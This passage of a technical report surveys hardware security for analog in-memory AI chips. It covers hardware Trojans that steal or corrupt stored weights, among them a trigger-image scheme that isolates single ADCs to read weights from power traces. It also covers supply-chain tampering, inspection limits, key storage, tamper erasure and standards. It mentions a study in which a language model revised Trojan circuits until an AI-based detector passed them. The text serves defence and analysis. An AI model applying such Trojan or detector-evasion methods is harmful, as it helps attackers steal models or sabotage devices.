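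Rewriting the weights can remove even changes too small to detect, but only if the chip reprograms every cell from scratch. Write-verify skips cells already within tolerance, so a repair that starts by verifying would keep an attacker's carefully chosen small errors. Erasing first replaces those errors with new random ones, which are far less harmful.

Each repair rewrites the weights, which uses up one of the cells' write cycles. Flash cells rated for 100,000 cycles could take a complete rewrite every hour for about 11 years, so a daily or weekly schedule causes little wear. Other memory types can be less durable, and cells written too often get stuck at one value. An attacker who can trigger repairs at will could therefore wear out the chip.

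Time may be the larger problem. Yan, Hu and Shi (2024), in *U-SWIM*, cite an estimate that programming ResNet-18 with write-verify on every cell can take more than a week, though a commercial chip presumably programs many cells in parallel. *U-SWIM* extends SWIM, the selective method that Qin and colleagues summarise. The chip programs all the weights roughly, then verifies them in batches, starting with the most sensitive 5%, and stops as soon as the network is accurate enough. This was up to ten times as fast as verifying every weight.

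To find the sensitive weights, the method estimates how much random errors raise the network's loss $f$, the quantity that training minimises:

$$E[\Delta f] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i^2}\, E[(\Delta w_i)^2].$$

After training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of changing a weight depends only on the curvature. A weight is worth verifying if the loss curves steeply around it or if its cell is imprecise. In a small test network, a measure based on these two criteria had a correlation of 0.83 with the accuracy lost, compared with 0.45 for the size of the weight.

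The formula leaves out the combined effect of errors in different weights, because independent errors cancel on average. Errors from a fresh rewrite are independent, unlike an attacker's, so the method is suitable for repair as long as the attacker doesn't control the programming. It makes later checks harder, because cells that skipped verification can be well off their targets from the start, and a comparison with the reference copy has to allow for that.

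### Moving weights away from damaged cells

Rewriting doesn't fix stuck cells, but the owner can move the important weights elsewhere. *ARMOR-IMC* (Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi, 2026) simulated this for magnetic memory. Its three-layer network for reading handwritten digits scored only 69% without faults. Without protection, random flips in 5% of the stored bits reduced this to 66.25%, and flips in 25% reduced it to 23.25%.

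They divided the arrays into blocks of 32 × 32 cells and flipped 50–90% of the bits in one block at a time to see how much accuracy each block cost. The method compares the damaged weights with a clean copy, finds the worst block, and swaps its contents with those of a more tolerant block in the same layer. The last layer has only three blocks and gained most. With 90% of the bits flipped, its accuracy rose from 17% to 34%, which is still half the normal figure. In the second layer, swapping at a 50% flip rate lowered accuracy from 61% to 58%, because few blocks had the right shape to trade places. (The scheme also adds a random load to disguise the chip's power use. It costs 6.5% more power, and the researchers did not test it with a full power attack.)

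Whether remapping helps against a deliberate attacker depends on when the attack happens. Chowdhury and colleagues remapped the weights once, before the chip went into use, and tested the method only on random flips. It could avoid cells that someone weakened before the remapping, because those defects already exist when the owner makes the map. An attacker who comes later and can read the cells will find the important weights in their new positions and change them.

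A secret arrangement of the weights would be more useful against someone who can disturb cells but not read them, such as an attacker with a laser. SANAI's keyed grouping relies on the same idea. Even then, the attacker can damage one area after another and see which ones change the answers. The owner can respond only by moving the weights again, which uses up more write cycles.

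## Malicious changes made during design and manufacture

Checking a chip's weights against a signed file works only if the checking circuits work correctly. Someone who handled the chip before its owner received it may have altered those circuits, the ADCs or the cell material. Such an alteration, called a hardware Trojan, usually has a trigger, which responds to a rare event, and a payload, which does the damage. In the four-cell example, the trigger could be a few logic gates that detect one particular image, and the payload could be a switch that diverts the current from column 2. The array would normally deliver 12 and 10 µA, but 12 and 0 µA once that image had appeared.

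A trigger can also be analog. *LATENT* (Chaudhuri, Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty, 2025) describes an earlier design called A2, in which a capacitor gains a little charge each time the processor performs a rare operation. The payload starts when the charge reaches a threshold.

Lillis and colleagues count the chip company's own designers and the makers of its design software among possible supply-chain attackers, but say that most concern centres on the factory. A packager, who puts the finished chip into its housing, has less scope to alter the circuits but could swap the chip or add a component. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single person with access to the layout file can replace a standard logic cell with another from the same library, and the factory will make the altered design without noticing.

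### A Trojan that isolates single weights

*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed Trojan for analog AI hardware, which steals the weights. The Trojan is meant for attackers who measure a chip's power at the supply and see only the total current of all the columns, such as 12 µA when only row 1 of the four-cell array is on.

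The Trojan isolates a column by stopping the other columns' ADCs. In the simulated chip, each ADC charges a small capacitor with its column's current, then emits a pulse and starts again whenever the voltage reaches a threshold. A larger current produces more frequent pulses. The Trojan adds a switch to each ADC that can divert the current before it reaches the capacitor, which stops the pulses. The array still draws 12 µA, but the only pulses in the power trace come from the one working ADC, and their frequency reveals its column's current.

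If the attacker also drives one row at a time, each measurement concerns a single cell.

| Row driven | ADC left working | Current it converts | Weight revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, 0.2 V | Column 1 | 10 µA | 50 µS |
| Row 1, 0.2 V | Column 2 | 2 µA | 10 µS |
| Row 2, 0.1 V | Column 1 | 2 µA | 20 µS |
| Row 2, 0.1 V | Column 2 | 8 µA | 80 µS |

To use the Trojan, the attacker buys a device and feeds it an image containing a secret pattern of pixels, which switches off all the ADCs but one. The attacker then sends a second image with a single dark pixel, which drives one row, and records the power trace. The attacker breaks the trace down into its frequencies and looks for the closest match in a library of reference traces prepared in advance. Sending the first image again switches the ADCs back on, and another pattern selects the next ADC.

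Whoever plants the Trojan doesn't need to know the weights, which may not exist yet. Even if the owner trains the model later and programs it into the chip in a secure room, an accomplice who knows the pattern can still extract the model. The Trojan would also undermine weight hiding, because it exposes the readings of single columns.

Wu and colleagues simulated a network with about 41,000 weights that reads handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. They tried four types of memory cell and recovered more than 90% of the weights in most settings. The clearest exception was ferroelectric memory with a low-resolution ADC, where they recovered 64.1%. Adding two bits of ADC resolution raised this to 97.1%.

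A coarse ADC misses weights because it is built to measure the summed current of many cells, and the current from one cell may be too small to produce a pulse. If the ADC in the example needed 4 µA for its first pulse, the two 2 µA measurements in the table would produce no pulse. The researchers assigned the missed weights the lowest conductance, a reasonable guess because the ADC misses only small currents. This also explains how a copy can work well with some weights missing. With 5-bit ADCs, the copies' accuracy was within 2.65% of the original's for all four cell types, and in some settings the copy was more accurate.

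The researchers wanted the Trojan to take up less than 0.5% of the chip's area so that tests would be unlikely to find it. The slides for Wu and colleagues' talk give a range of 0.28% to 0.87%, which suggests that some versions exceed that limit. A secret pattern with more pixels needs more transistors, which makes the Trojan larger, but is less likely to occur by chance. With 50 to 75 pixels, about one in 1,000 random inputs triggered a Trojan by accident. Because the trigger holds its state, an accidental activation would leave an ADC silent until the pattern appeared again, and a careful tester might notice that.

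Wu and colleagues suggest layout masking, which is meant to stop an attacker from adding circuits to the finished layout. They expect it to increase power and area by about 10%, which they consider too much for small battery-powered devices. They did not design or test a masked chip, so they have not shown how well the defence would work. An ADC with only four or eight levels would also hide most of the weights, but it would restrict the chip to small networks.

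All these results come from simulation, though a fairly realistic one that included variation between cells, a transistor-level model of the ADC in a 65-nanometre process, and electrical noise from neighbouring circuits. The main uncertainty is whether the attack works with other kinds of ADC. The researchers expect it would, since every ADC has some switching activity, but they tested only the pulse-counting type. They also left larger networks to future work.

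### Trojans that change the answers

Other Trojans are meant to corrupt the results. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes one hidden in a single neuron of a spiking network. The attacker is the chip's supplier, who also trains the customer's model and can therefore identify the neuron whose failure does the most damage. The supplier's software then assigns that neuron to the altered circuit. A crafted input makes the neuron emit a sequence of pulses that never occurs in normal use, which triggers the Trojan. The neuron then fires constantly, whatever the input. Sorrentino and colleagues report that the version for digital chips added 0.138% to the logic and 0.028% to the power.

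An attacker at the factory may be able to tamper with a chip by changing its materials, without adding a circuit. *S-Tune* (2024) considers such a change to magnetic memory cells. Each cell has two magnetic layers separated by an insulating oxide layer about a nanometre thick, and its resistance rises exponentially with the oxide's thickness. Someone in charge of the manufacturing step that forms the oxide could make it slightly thinner across the whole wafer without seeing the circuit design. The cells would then conduct more current when the chip reads them, and a large enough current flips a cell's magnetic state. In a crossbar, currents from neighbouring cells can add to the effect.

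The paper's simulated network reads handwritten digits. Flipping 0.05% of its weights, about 80 of 159,000, raised the error rate for 0, 4 and 9, lowered it for 1, 5, 6 and 7, and left 2, 3 and 8 unchanged. The researchers conclude that an attacker could use such a change to make a chip misread certain digits.

The evidence for this is weak. The test used only 100 images, about ten per digit, so a single image changes a digit's error rate by about ten percentage points. The network already misread 41% of the images before any tampering, and 58% after the researchers restricted its weights to two levels. The flips added only another 2%. The researchers put the flips in one row of weights, but a thinner oxide would affect the whole array. The attacker also couldn't control which digits the network misread. By the paper's figures, cells are safe from flipping only when the oxide is thicker than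 about 1.05 to 1.1 nanometres, but the normal thickness is 1 nanometre, so even an untampered chip would be at risk.

*S-Tune* proposes testing the arrays whenever the chip starts, scoring each one by how far its cells deviate, and moving important weights away from the worst areas. It gives no results for this defence.

### What researchers have built

Nobody is known to have built a hardware Trojan into a fabricated analog AI chip. Raptis and colleagues have run their digital version on a programmable chip, but their evidence for the analog neuron comes from a transistor-level analysis.

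The closest physical experiment, reported in *Hardware Trojans based on two-dimensional memtransistors* (Wali, Ravichandran and Das, 2023), used logic gates built from transistors that also store charge, a kind of device that in-memory computing can use. A brief high-voltage pulse changed the stored charge and made the gates give wrong outputs. One NOT gate gave the same output for every input with a 2 V supply but worked normally at 5 V, so a test at the higher voltage would have missed the fault. The two stored states become indistinguishable after about 15 hours, after which an investigator would find no trace of the change.

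This is closer to writing a false value into a memory cell than to planting a circuit. Wali and colleagues say the method applies equally to other in-memory technologies, including resistive and phase-change memory, but they tested only their own devices.

### Why variation hides a Trojan

Factory tests of an analog chip have to tolerate small deviations, so a Trojan that causes only small deviations can go undetected. *Security Protection for Magnetic Tunnel Junction* (2017) describes a built-in test for malicious changes to magnetic cells. With a tolerance of 1%, the test raised false alarms for half of one set of healthy cells and 95% of another. Widening the tolerance to 25% reduced these figures to zero and 10%, but it also lets much larger malicious changes go undetected.

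Write-verify may conceal a Trojan. Suppose the payload's switch leaks 5% of column 2's current when it is off. The column would then deliver 9.5 µA instead of 10. But if write-verify measures the cells through the same wire, it will raise their conductances by about 5%, which returns the output to 10 µA. Lillis and colleagues note that in arrays without a transistor at each cell, it is also hard to tell a Trojan's effects from ordinary sneak currents.

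Testers can also look for the extra power that a Trojan uses. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), power measurements can typically detect Trojans down to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the size of the original design. The weight-stealing Trojan is about a two-hundredth of that size, so it should be large enough to find, but it uses little power while inactive. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, the altered circuit's signal-to-noise ratio differed from the clean one's by less than 1.75 decibels, a factor of about 1.5. Whether a tester would notice this depends on how much clean chips differ from each other. The comparison also needs a chip that the tester knows to be clean, and there may not be one if the factory is the suspect.

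Variation also makes the attacker's work harder. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of Trojans in analog sensors, explains that the sensor has to stay accurate until the attack begins and that the trigger has to work reliably despite noise and differences between components. An attacker would face the same difficulties with an analog AI chip.

### What inspection can find

In the most thorough inspection, an inspector grinds or etches a chip down to its transistors, photographs them with an electron microscope and compares the images with the design. This should reveal the extra transistors and capacitors of the weight-stealing Trojan, as long as the inspector has the original layout and examines the right chips. These images don't show the thickness of an oxide layer, so they wouldn't reveal the change to the magnetic cells.

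Some altered logic also looks normal. Dorschel and colleagues examined images of four digital chips, made in processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every process they found pairs of logic cells that look alike from the back of the chip but do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. The smallest process had the most such pairs. The researchers used these pairs to design a backdoor for a small processor that gives an attacker privileges reserved for trusted software. The M1108 has a small processor in every tile. Designers can avoid these pairs with little effect on area or speed, which makes this one of the lower-overhead defences available.

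Inspection destroys the chip, so a customer can examine only a few. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a factory may alter only part of a batch. If 1% of the chips contain a Trojan, a customer who inspects ten has about a 10% chance of finding one. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues it needs a particle accelerator to resolve enough detail.

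Inspection also can't help if the Trojan is already in the design, because the chip will match the drawings exactly.

### Split manufacturing, design checks and acceptance tests

In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and another adds the wiring above them, so neither has the complete design and the first doesn't know what each transistor is for. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) combines this with coded checks that run while the chip operates, and demonstrates the approach on test chips that can imitate Trojans. The approach applies to digital systems, whose results are exact.

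An analog array would probably gain less from split manufacturing. Its regular grid makes the ADCs easy to recognise, and the paper on the weight-stealing Trojan cites evidence that a factory can work out which wires to tap from its knowledge of how layout software places circuits. Resistive and magnetic cells usually sit among the wiring layers, so the second factory would still control their materials.

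Design checks look for suspicious circuits before manufacture. FANCI, for example, flags wires that rarely affect the output, because a dormant trigger behaves this way. It analyses the circuit description, so it can't catch a Trojan added later to the layout. Trojans can also enter through automated design tools. *FINN-Tro* (2026) inserted one into a digital AI accelerator while the software was generating the hardware, without changing the model or its weights. The Trojan went undetected throughout the design process and reduced the network's accuracy on a real programmable chip.

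Acceptance tests run the finished chip on known inputs. They find always-on changes that noticeably reduce accuracy, but will probably miss a trigger that needs a particular pattern of 50 pixels. *Dynamic Faults based Hardware Trojan Design in STT-MRAM* describes a trigger for magnetic memory that standard memory tests can't detect. *Hardware Trojans of Computing-In-Memories* proposes a Trojan for a chip's computing mode, so a tester who only writes and reads individual cells might never activate it. A customer should therefore test the array while many rows are on, as they are in normal use.

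Attackers can also use AI to get past a detector. In *LATENT*, Chaudhuri and colleagues had a language model add components to an analog circuit, check the result with a detector also based on a language model, and revise the circuit until it passed. The Trojans were active over about 16% of the circuit's operating range on average and reduced performance by 11.3% when active. The team rebuilt the detector because its code was not public, so the original might have caught more Trojans. They tested general analog circuits, and no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a Trojan detector on an analog AI chip.

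## Controlling access to the device and protecting it physically

Once a chip has gone through inspection and acceptance tests and entered service, its security depends on who can use which functions and on how well the hardware resists someone who ignores those restrictions. An owner has reason to restrict three functions.

| Function | Who needs it | What enforces the limit | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
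| Running the model | The user | A log-in, or a key the chip needs | Taking over the host computer, moving the card to another one |
| Reading cells or raw column outputs | Factory testers, the chip's own write-verify circuit | Locked test and debug ports | A fault that opens the lock, a stolen unlocking key |
| Writing new weights | The model's owner | A signature check before programming | A fault that skips the check, a stolen signing key |

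### Running, reading and rewriting

In most products, the host computer checks who the user is, and the accelerator processes whatever the host sends. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker with administrator rights on the host can reach the data there without attacking the accelerator. If the chip sits on a plug-in card, as in one version of Mythic's M1076, a thief can get around the log-in even more easily by moving the card to another computer and running the model there.

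To prevent this, the card itself has to authenticate the host. It could send the host a fresh random number and keep its ADCs off until the host returns the correct code, calculated from that number and a shared secret. The random numbers are easy to supply, since the resistive-memory design in *A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array* generates 357 million random bits a second from its own array. But a device that runs unattended, like a drone, has to store the secret on board, so a thief who takes the whole drone gets both the card and the secret.

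Reading the stored weights is easier to restrict because no user needs to do it. The designer can't remove the read circuits, since write-verify uses them, but can stop their output from leaving the chip. Otherwise a thief could copy the weights quickly. According to Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2021), the M1076's PCIe link carries up to 2 gigabytes a second, enough to move 80 million 8-bit weights in 40 milliseconds.

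A lock on the programming port can be permanent or conditional. Microchip's *Security Features* describes a permanent lock for the company's digital controllers, which blocks the port from writing or erasing flash. Such a lock also prevents the manufacturer from correcting the model or examining a faulty chip that a customer returns. A conditional lock opens the port only for a signed certificate. The certificate should name one chip's serial number, so that a leaked certificate doesn't open every chip of that type.

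The chip checks the owner's signature on new weights before it programs any cells. The safe way is to copy the data into the chip, check that copy and program from it. If the chip instead checks a file in external flash and then reads the file again to program it, an attacker with access to the board can swap the file in between. A model of 80 million weights probably won't fit in the chip's working memory, so the owner would sign a list of hashes, one per block, and the chip would check each block against its hash as it arrives.

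### Where the keys are

All these checks depend on keys, and a chip can store a key in fuses, keep it in volatile memory or regenerate it from a PUF, a circuit that turns manufacturing differences into a secret. Digital chips usually use fuses. STMicroelectronics' *Security with STM32N6* describes a digital edge-AI controller whose only on-chip non-volatile memory is 1.5 kilobytes of fuses, which the factory fills before the external flash is attached. The fuses could hold the row orders of only about 17 shuffled arrays of 128 rows, but one 128-bit key is enough if the chip derives the others from it. The factory can't change a fuse after setting it, and a well-equipped laboratory may be able to read it.

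Volatile memory loses its key without power, so the device needs a battery to keep the key or a server to send it again. The key can also leave an imprint on the memory cells, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which a secret held in SRAM later leaked this way. Moving the key around or regularly inverting its bits reduces the imprint.

A PUF doesn't store the key, and some PUFs can also prove a chip's identity. During manufacture the owner sends the chip many challenges and records its responses, then later repeats a challenge and checks that the response matches. An attacker who collects enough challenge-response pairs can train a model that predicts the rest. *PUFiM* describes a ferroelectric design that combines such a PUF with computing in the same array. The design resisted such modelling with up to 10 million samples. Even with 95% of the key leaked, the stolen network lost more than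 60% of its accuracy. That compares well with DualSecure, where a key with only half its positions correct already left the stolen network too accurate.

Nanowerk (2026) reports on a magnetic device that generates a key, conceals it, and makes any access to it physically observable. The device still needs engineering work before anyone can sell it.

### A magnetic chip with access control

Chiu and colleagues have gone furthest in combining access control with magnetic in-memory computing. Their fabricated chip, reported in *Nature Electronics* in 2023, has access control against probing with the power on or off. When the power is off, no circuit can block access, so the stored data must be useless without a key that the unpowered chip doesn't contain. When the power is on, the chip has the key and uses it, so it must answer only authorized requests. In their commentary *Secure computing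 with MRAM* (2023), Cai, Liu and Yang attribute the chip's security and efficiency to a physically unclonable function (PUF) made from magnetic memory and integrated with ordinary transistor circuits.

The group's 2022 conference paper on an earlier design gives the clearest performance figures. It describes a 4-megabit magnetic memory in a 22-nanometre process that reads and decrypts data at 192 gigabytes a second and performs between 25.1 and 55.1 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. EnCharge AI advertises up to 40 trillion for an analog processor core in *EN100*, with no stated encryption. The protected design therefore looks competitive, though high efficiency is easier to reach in a memory block on a test chip than in a complete product. The 2022 figures cover the whole memory block and don't separate out the encryption overhead.

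The 2022 design decrypts the weights as they leave the cells and multiplies them in digital logic beside the array. This near-memory approach avoids the conflict between encryption and summed currents. It therefore shows that computing with encrypted non-volatile weights can be fast and efficient, but not that it can be done in a crossbar like the one in the four-cell example.

### How long an erasure takes

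If the device detects an attack, it can erase the weights before the attacker reaches them. Cutting the power is almost enough to do this in a volatile array, but non-volatile cells keep their contents without power, so the chip has to stay powered long enough to rewrite every cell.

Published speeds give an idea of how long writing or erasing a memory takes. *A 22nm 20Mb Embedded MRAM with 5Gbps Read and 1Gbps Programming* (Hendrickson, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a magnetic memory that writes one gigabit a second. Semiconductor Digest (2022) reports 5.8 megabytes a second for a 32-megabit magnetic test chip from Renesas. Flash erases in blocks, and the datasheet for an ordinary 16-megabit SuperFlash chip gives a typical time of 35 milliseconds to erase the whole chip.

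| What the chip erases | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20-megabit magnetic memory | 1 gigabit a second | 20 milliseconds |
| 32-megabit magnetic memory | 5.8 megabytes a second | 0.7 seconds |
| 16-megabit SuperFlash chip | Whole chip at once | 35 milliseconds |
| 32 megabytes of weights, as in the MLX300 | Either magnetic speed | 0.26 to 5.5 seconds |
| A 1,088-bit key | Either magnetic speed | 1 to 23 microseconds |

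(The MLX300 uses resistive memory, so its row is only a rough guide.)

An attacker can interrupt an erasure by cutting the power, so the device needs its own energy reserve. Suppose the erasure draws 0.1 watts and the reserve is a capacitor that discharges from 3.3 to 1.8 volts, releasing about 3.8 joules per farad. An erasure lasting 0.7 seconds then needs 18 millifarads, which is bulky for a small board. One lasting 20 milliseconds needs about half a millifarad, and erasing the key needs less than a microfarad, which fits on any board.

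An interrupted erasure may also leave the thief with a useful part of the model. If the chip has wiped only half the layers, the thief can keep the others and retrain the missing ones.

A quick erasure can leave traces of the data even when it finishes. Suppose the alarm sends one pulse to each cell of the four-cell array, and the cells at 50, 10, 20 and 80 µS fall to 12, 10, 10.5 and 14 µS. The ADC in the example outputs about 3 µA for both columns, but someone with a better instrument can still tell which cells had high conductances. In 2005 Skorobogatov showed that some microcontrollers' flash memory kept recoverable traces of its data after a normal erase. Pulsing the cells until they all reach the same limit, or writing random values first, removes more of the pattern but takes longer.

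If the weights are scrambled, a careful design would erase the key first, which is about 30,000 times faster than erasing the Renesas memory. It would then erase as many weights as the energy allows, because an attacker who broke the scrambling could recover any that remained.

Heating a memory chip is not a reliable substitute for rewriting it when the stored data must be erased. According to SemiWiki, TSMC designed its 22-nanometre magnetic memory to keep its data through 90 seconds of soldering at 260 °C. In the laboratory, TetraMem's academic partners have made resistive cells that work at up to 700 °C.

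### Sensors, shields and enclosures

Chips commonly monitor their supply voltage and temperature to detect tampering, and some have a fine mesh of wires in the top metal layer that breaks when someone drills or polishes through it. Monitoring temperature is particularly useful on magnetic chips because, as *Hardware Security in Spin-Based Computing-In-Memory* (2020) explains, an attacker can cause Trojan-like effects by manipulating the temperature, without altering the circuit. A shield of magnetic alloy in the package diverts an external field around the cells, although a strong enough magnet can saturate it.

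The thresholds are difficult to set. The M1076 works at chip temperatures from −40 to 85 °C, so an alarm that went off inside that range would destroy the model in ordinary use. But in Joardar and Chakrabarty's simulations of resistive memory, repeated writing already did severe damage at 75 °C. Voltage thresholds have a similar problem. The drops that corrupted Sapui's magnetic memory lasted tens of nanoseconds, and a detector fast enough to catch them will also react to harmless noise on the supply line.

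Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) found in *Chypnosis* that a fast enough drop in supply voltage can stop a programmable chip's circuits before its sensors can trigger an erasure, while its registers and SRAM keep their contents.

In *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD accepts that two of its older product families are probably affected and notes that the attack can apply to any chip without an effective response to low voltage. AMD suggests a clock monitor with a reset that doesn't need a running clock. The researchers tested this and found that it works, but AMD hasn't confirmed their result.

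For an analog chip, the finding matters mostly for keys and for weights in SRAM, because non-volatile weights remain stored anyway. It also undermines the plan of erasing the key first if the erasure needs a clock. Mitard and colleagues therefore also recommend protecting the circuit board, for instance by burying the supply line in its inner layers or putting the device in an enclosure that detects opening.

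A typical enclosure wraps the board in a foil of fine conductive tracks. A small circuit monitors the tracks continuously and erases the cryptographic key if a track breaks or touches another. Since a thief may switch the device off first, the circuit needs a battery, and the key is lost when the battery runs out. B-TREPID, a 2018 design, needs no battery because it measures the foil's electrical properties at start-up and derives the key from them. Drilling through the foil while the device is off changes those properties, so the key can no longer be derived.

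These enclosures come from payment terminals and from the modules that banks use to store keys. They add weight and cost, trap heat and make repairs difficult, so they suit a fixed industrial camera or a military system better than earbuds.

### What the standards and the law cover

FIPS 140-3 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that handles keys for federal agencies. It defines four levels of physical security.

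| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard coating, erasure if someone opens a cover, protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction with immediate erasure, active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, protection against induced faults |

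The standard protects keys and similar secrets, which do not include weights. A manufacturer could therefore certify the encryption block of an AI chip at level 3 and leave the analog array outside the certified boundary. Scrambling the weights would not count as encryption either, because the programme recognises only approved algorithms, which include AES but not row shuffling, sign flipping or the lightweight cipher PRESENT.

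Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, is more flexible because the manufacturer lists what the product protects in a document called the security target, and that list can include analog weights. Evaluators then attack the product and score each successful attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it took. Under the rules for smart cards, they score working out an attack separately from repeating it, and a product gets the highest rating only if every successful attack scores at least 31 points.

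Skorobogatov and Vertal's recovery of data from the airbag controller would score highly on the expertise and equipment required, while reading an array through an unlocked test port would score very low. No published certificate is known to cover analog weight storage, so evaluators have no agreed way of testing it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, is broader because it covers almost any product with digital elements that connects to another device or a network. It came into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

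Those requirements include access control, confidentiality and integrity for stored data "personal or other", and reporting of data corruption. Weights are stored data, so on a plain reading they are covered. The regulation gives encryption as one example of protecting confidentiality and allows other technical means, which could include locked ports and weight hiding. Manufacturers use a risk assessment to decide how much protection is appropriate.

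The act leaves model owners with two large gaps. Its integrity requirement concerns changes that the user hasn't authorised, so it does little against a user who wants to copy or alter the model in their own device. The act also exempts products developed only for defence or national security, as well as cars and medical devices that fall under their own EU rules. These exemptions cover several of the markets Mythic advertises.

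### What the manufacturers publish

None of the leading companies appears to publish a description of how its analog chips protect stored weights.

Mythic's M1076 brief lists the chip's interfaces, performance, operating temperature and compatible host processors, but no security features. Mythic's *Defense & Sensing* page promotes the chips for autonomous drones and ground forces "at the extreme tactical edge", where an enemy is most likely to capture one. The page mentions "hardware security" only in a sentence about supply chains in allied countries.

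TetraMem's May 2026 announcement of the MLX200 covers the manufacturing process, retention and intended uses, and RRAM-Info's *Tetramem* (2026) gives the MLX300's capacity and energy efficiency. Neither mentions security. EnCharge promises "secure responses" and recommends its larger card, with 128 gigabytes of memory, for "secure and sovereign multi-user environments". EnCharge seems to use "secure" to mean that data stays on the customer's own machine, since its page describes no encryption, memory isolation or key storage.

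Microchip documents security thoroughly for its other products. Its *Security Features* for one family of digital controllers lists signature checks on start-up code, key storage, secure updates and secure debugging. The company's material on memBrain, the analog version of its SuperFlash memory, has no equivalent. Its *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) recommends the cells for their efficiency and retention, and its *Computing-in-Memory Innovator Solves Speech Processing Challenges at the Edge* (2022) presents permanent storage of the model inside the array as an advantage. The 2022 announcement concerns a speech chip from Witinmem that was already in volume production, so analog chips with stored models have been on sale for years.

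Manufacturers may share security details with customers under confidentiality agreements, and an embedded processor can have secure boot even if its brochure doesn't mention it. A buyer should still assume there is no protection until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Military customers are already asking for more security. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes a $4.8 million project to build a secure GPU prototype because equipment in the field needs security "significantly beyond what is commercially supportable". That project concerns digital rather than analog hardware.

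### Why servers are not a simple model to copy

Cloud companies face a similar problem, since customers run valuable models on machines that someone else physically controls. They address it with confidential computing, which Anthropic's paper on confidential inference describes, using an industry definition, as computation inside a protected, hardware-based environment that can prove what it is running. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory and signs a statement about its hardware and software with a key that never leaves the chip. The customer sends the model only after checking that statement, a step called attestation.

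In 2025, researchers broke this protection by attaching equipment to the memory bus. The Hacker News' *New $50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Cloud Security Protections* (2025) reports that a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham did this with a $50 device placed between the processor and its memory. Another group's attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer DDR5 memory and recovered the keys that sign attestation statements. Both attacks exploited encryption that, for speed, always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to resist physical attacks of this kind.

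Non-volatile analog chips are not vulnerable to this attack because their weights stay off the memory bus in normal use. The EN100 is vulnerable to it, as the server is, but has no published equivalent of the server's encryption.

Attestation would still be useful for analog chips during updates. The owner could encrypt the model for one particular chip and release it only after that chip had proved its identity, which would stop a thief in the supply chain from copying the file. The chip's identity key is then as valuable as the model, because an attacker who steals it can imitate the chip in software and the owner will send the weights to the attacker's computer.
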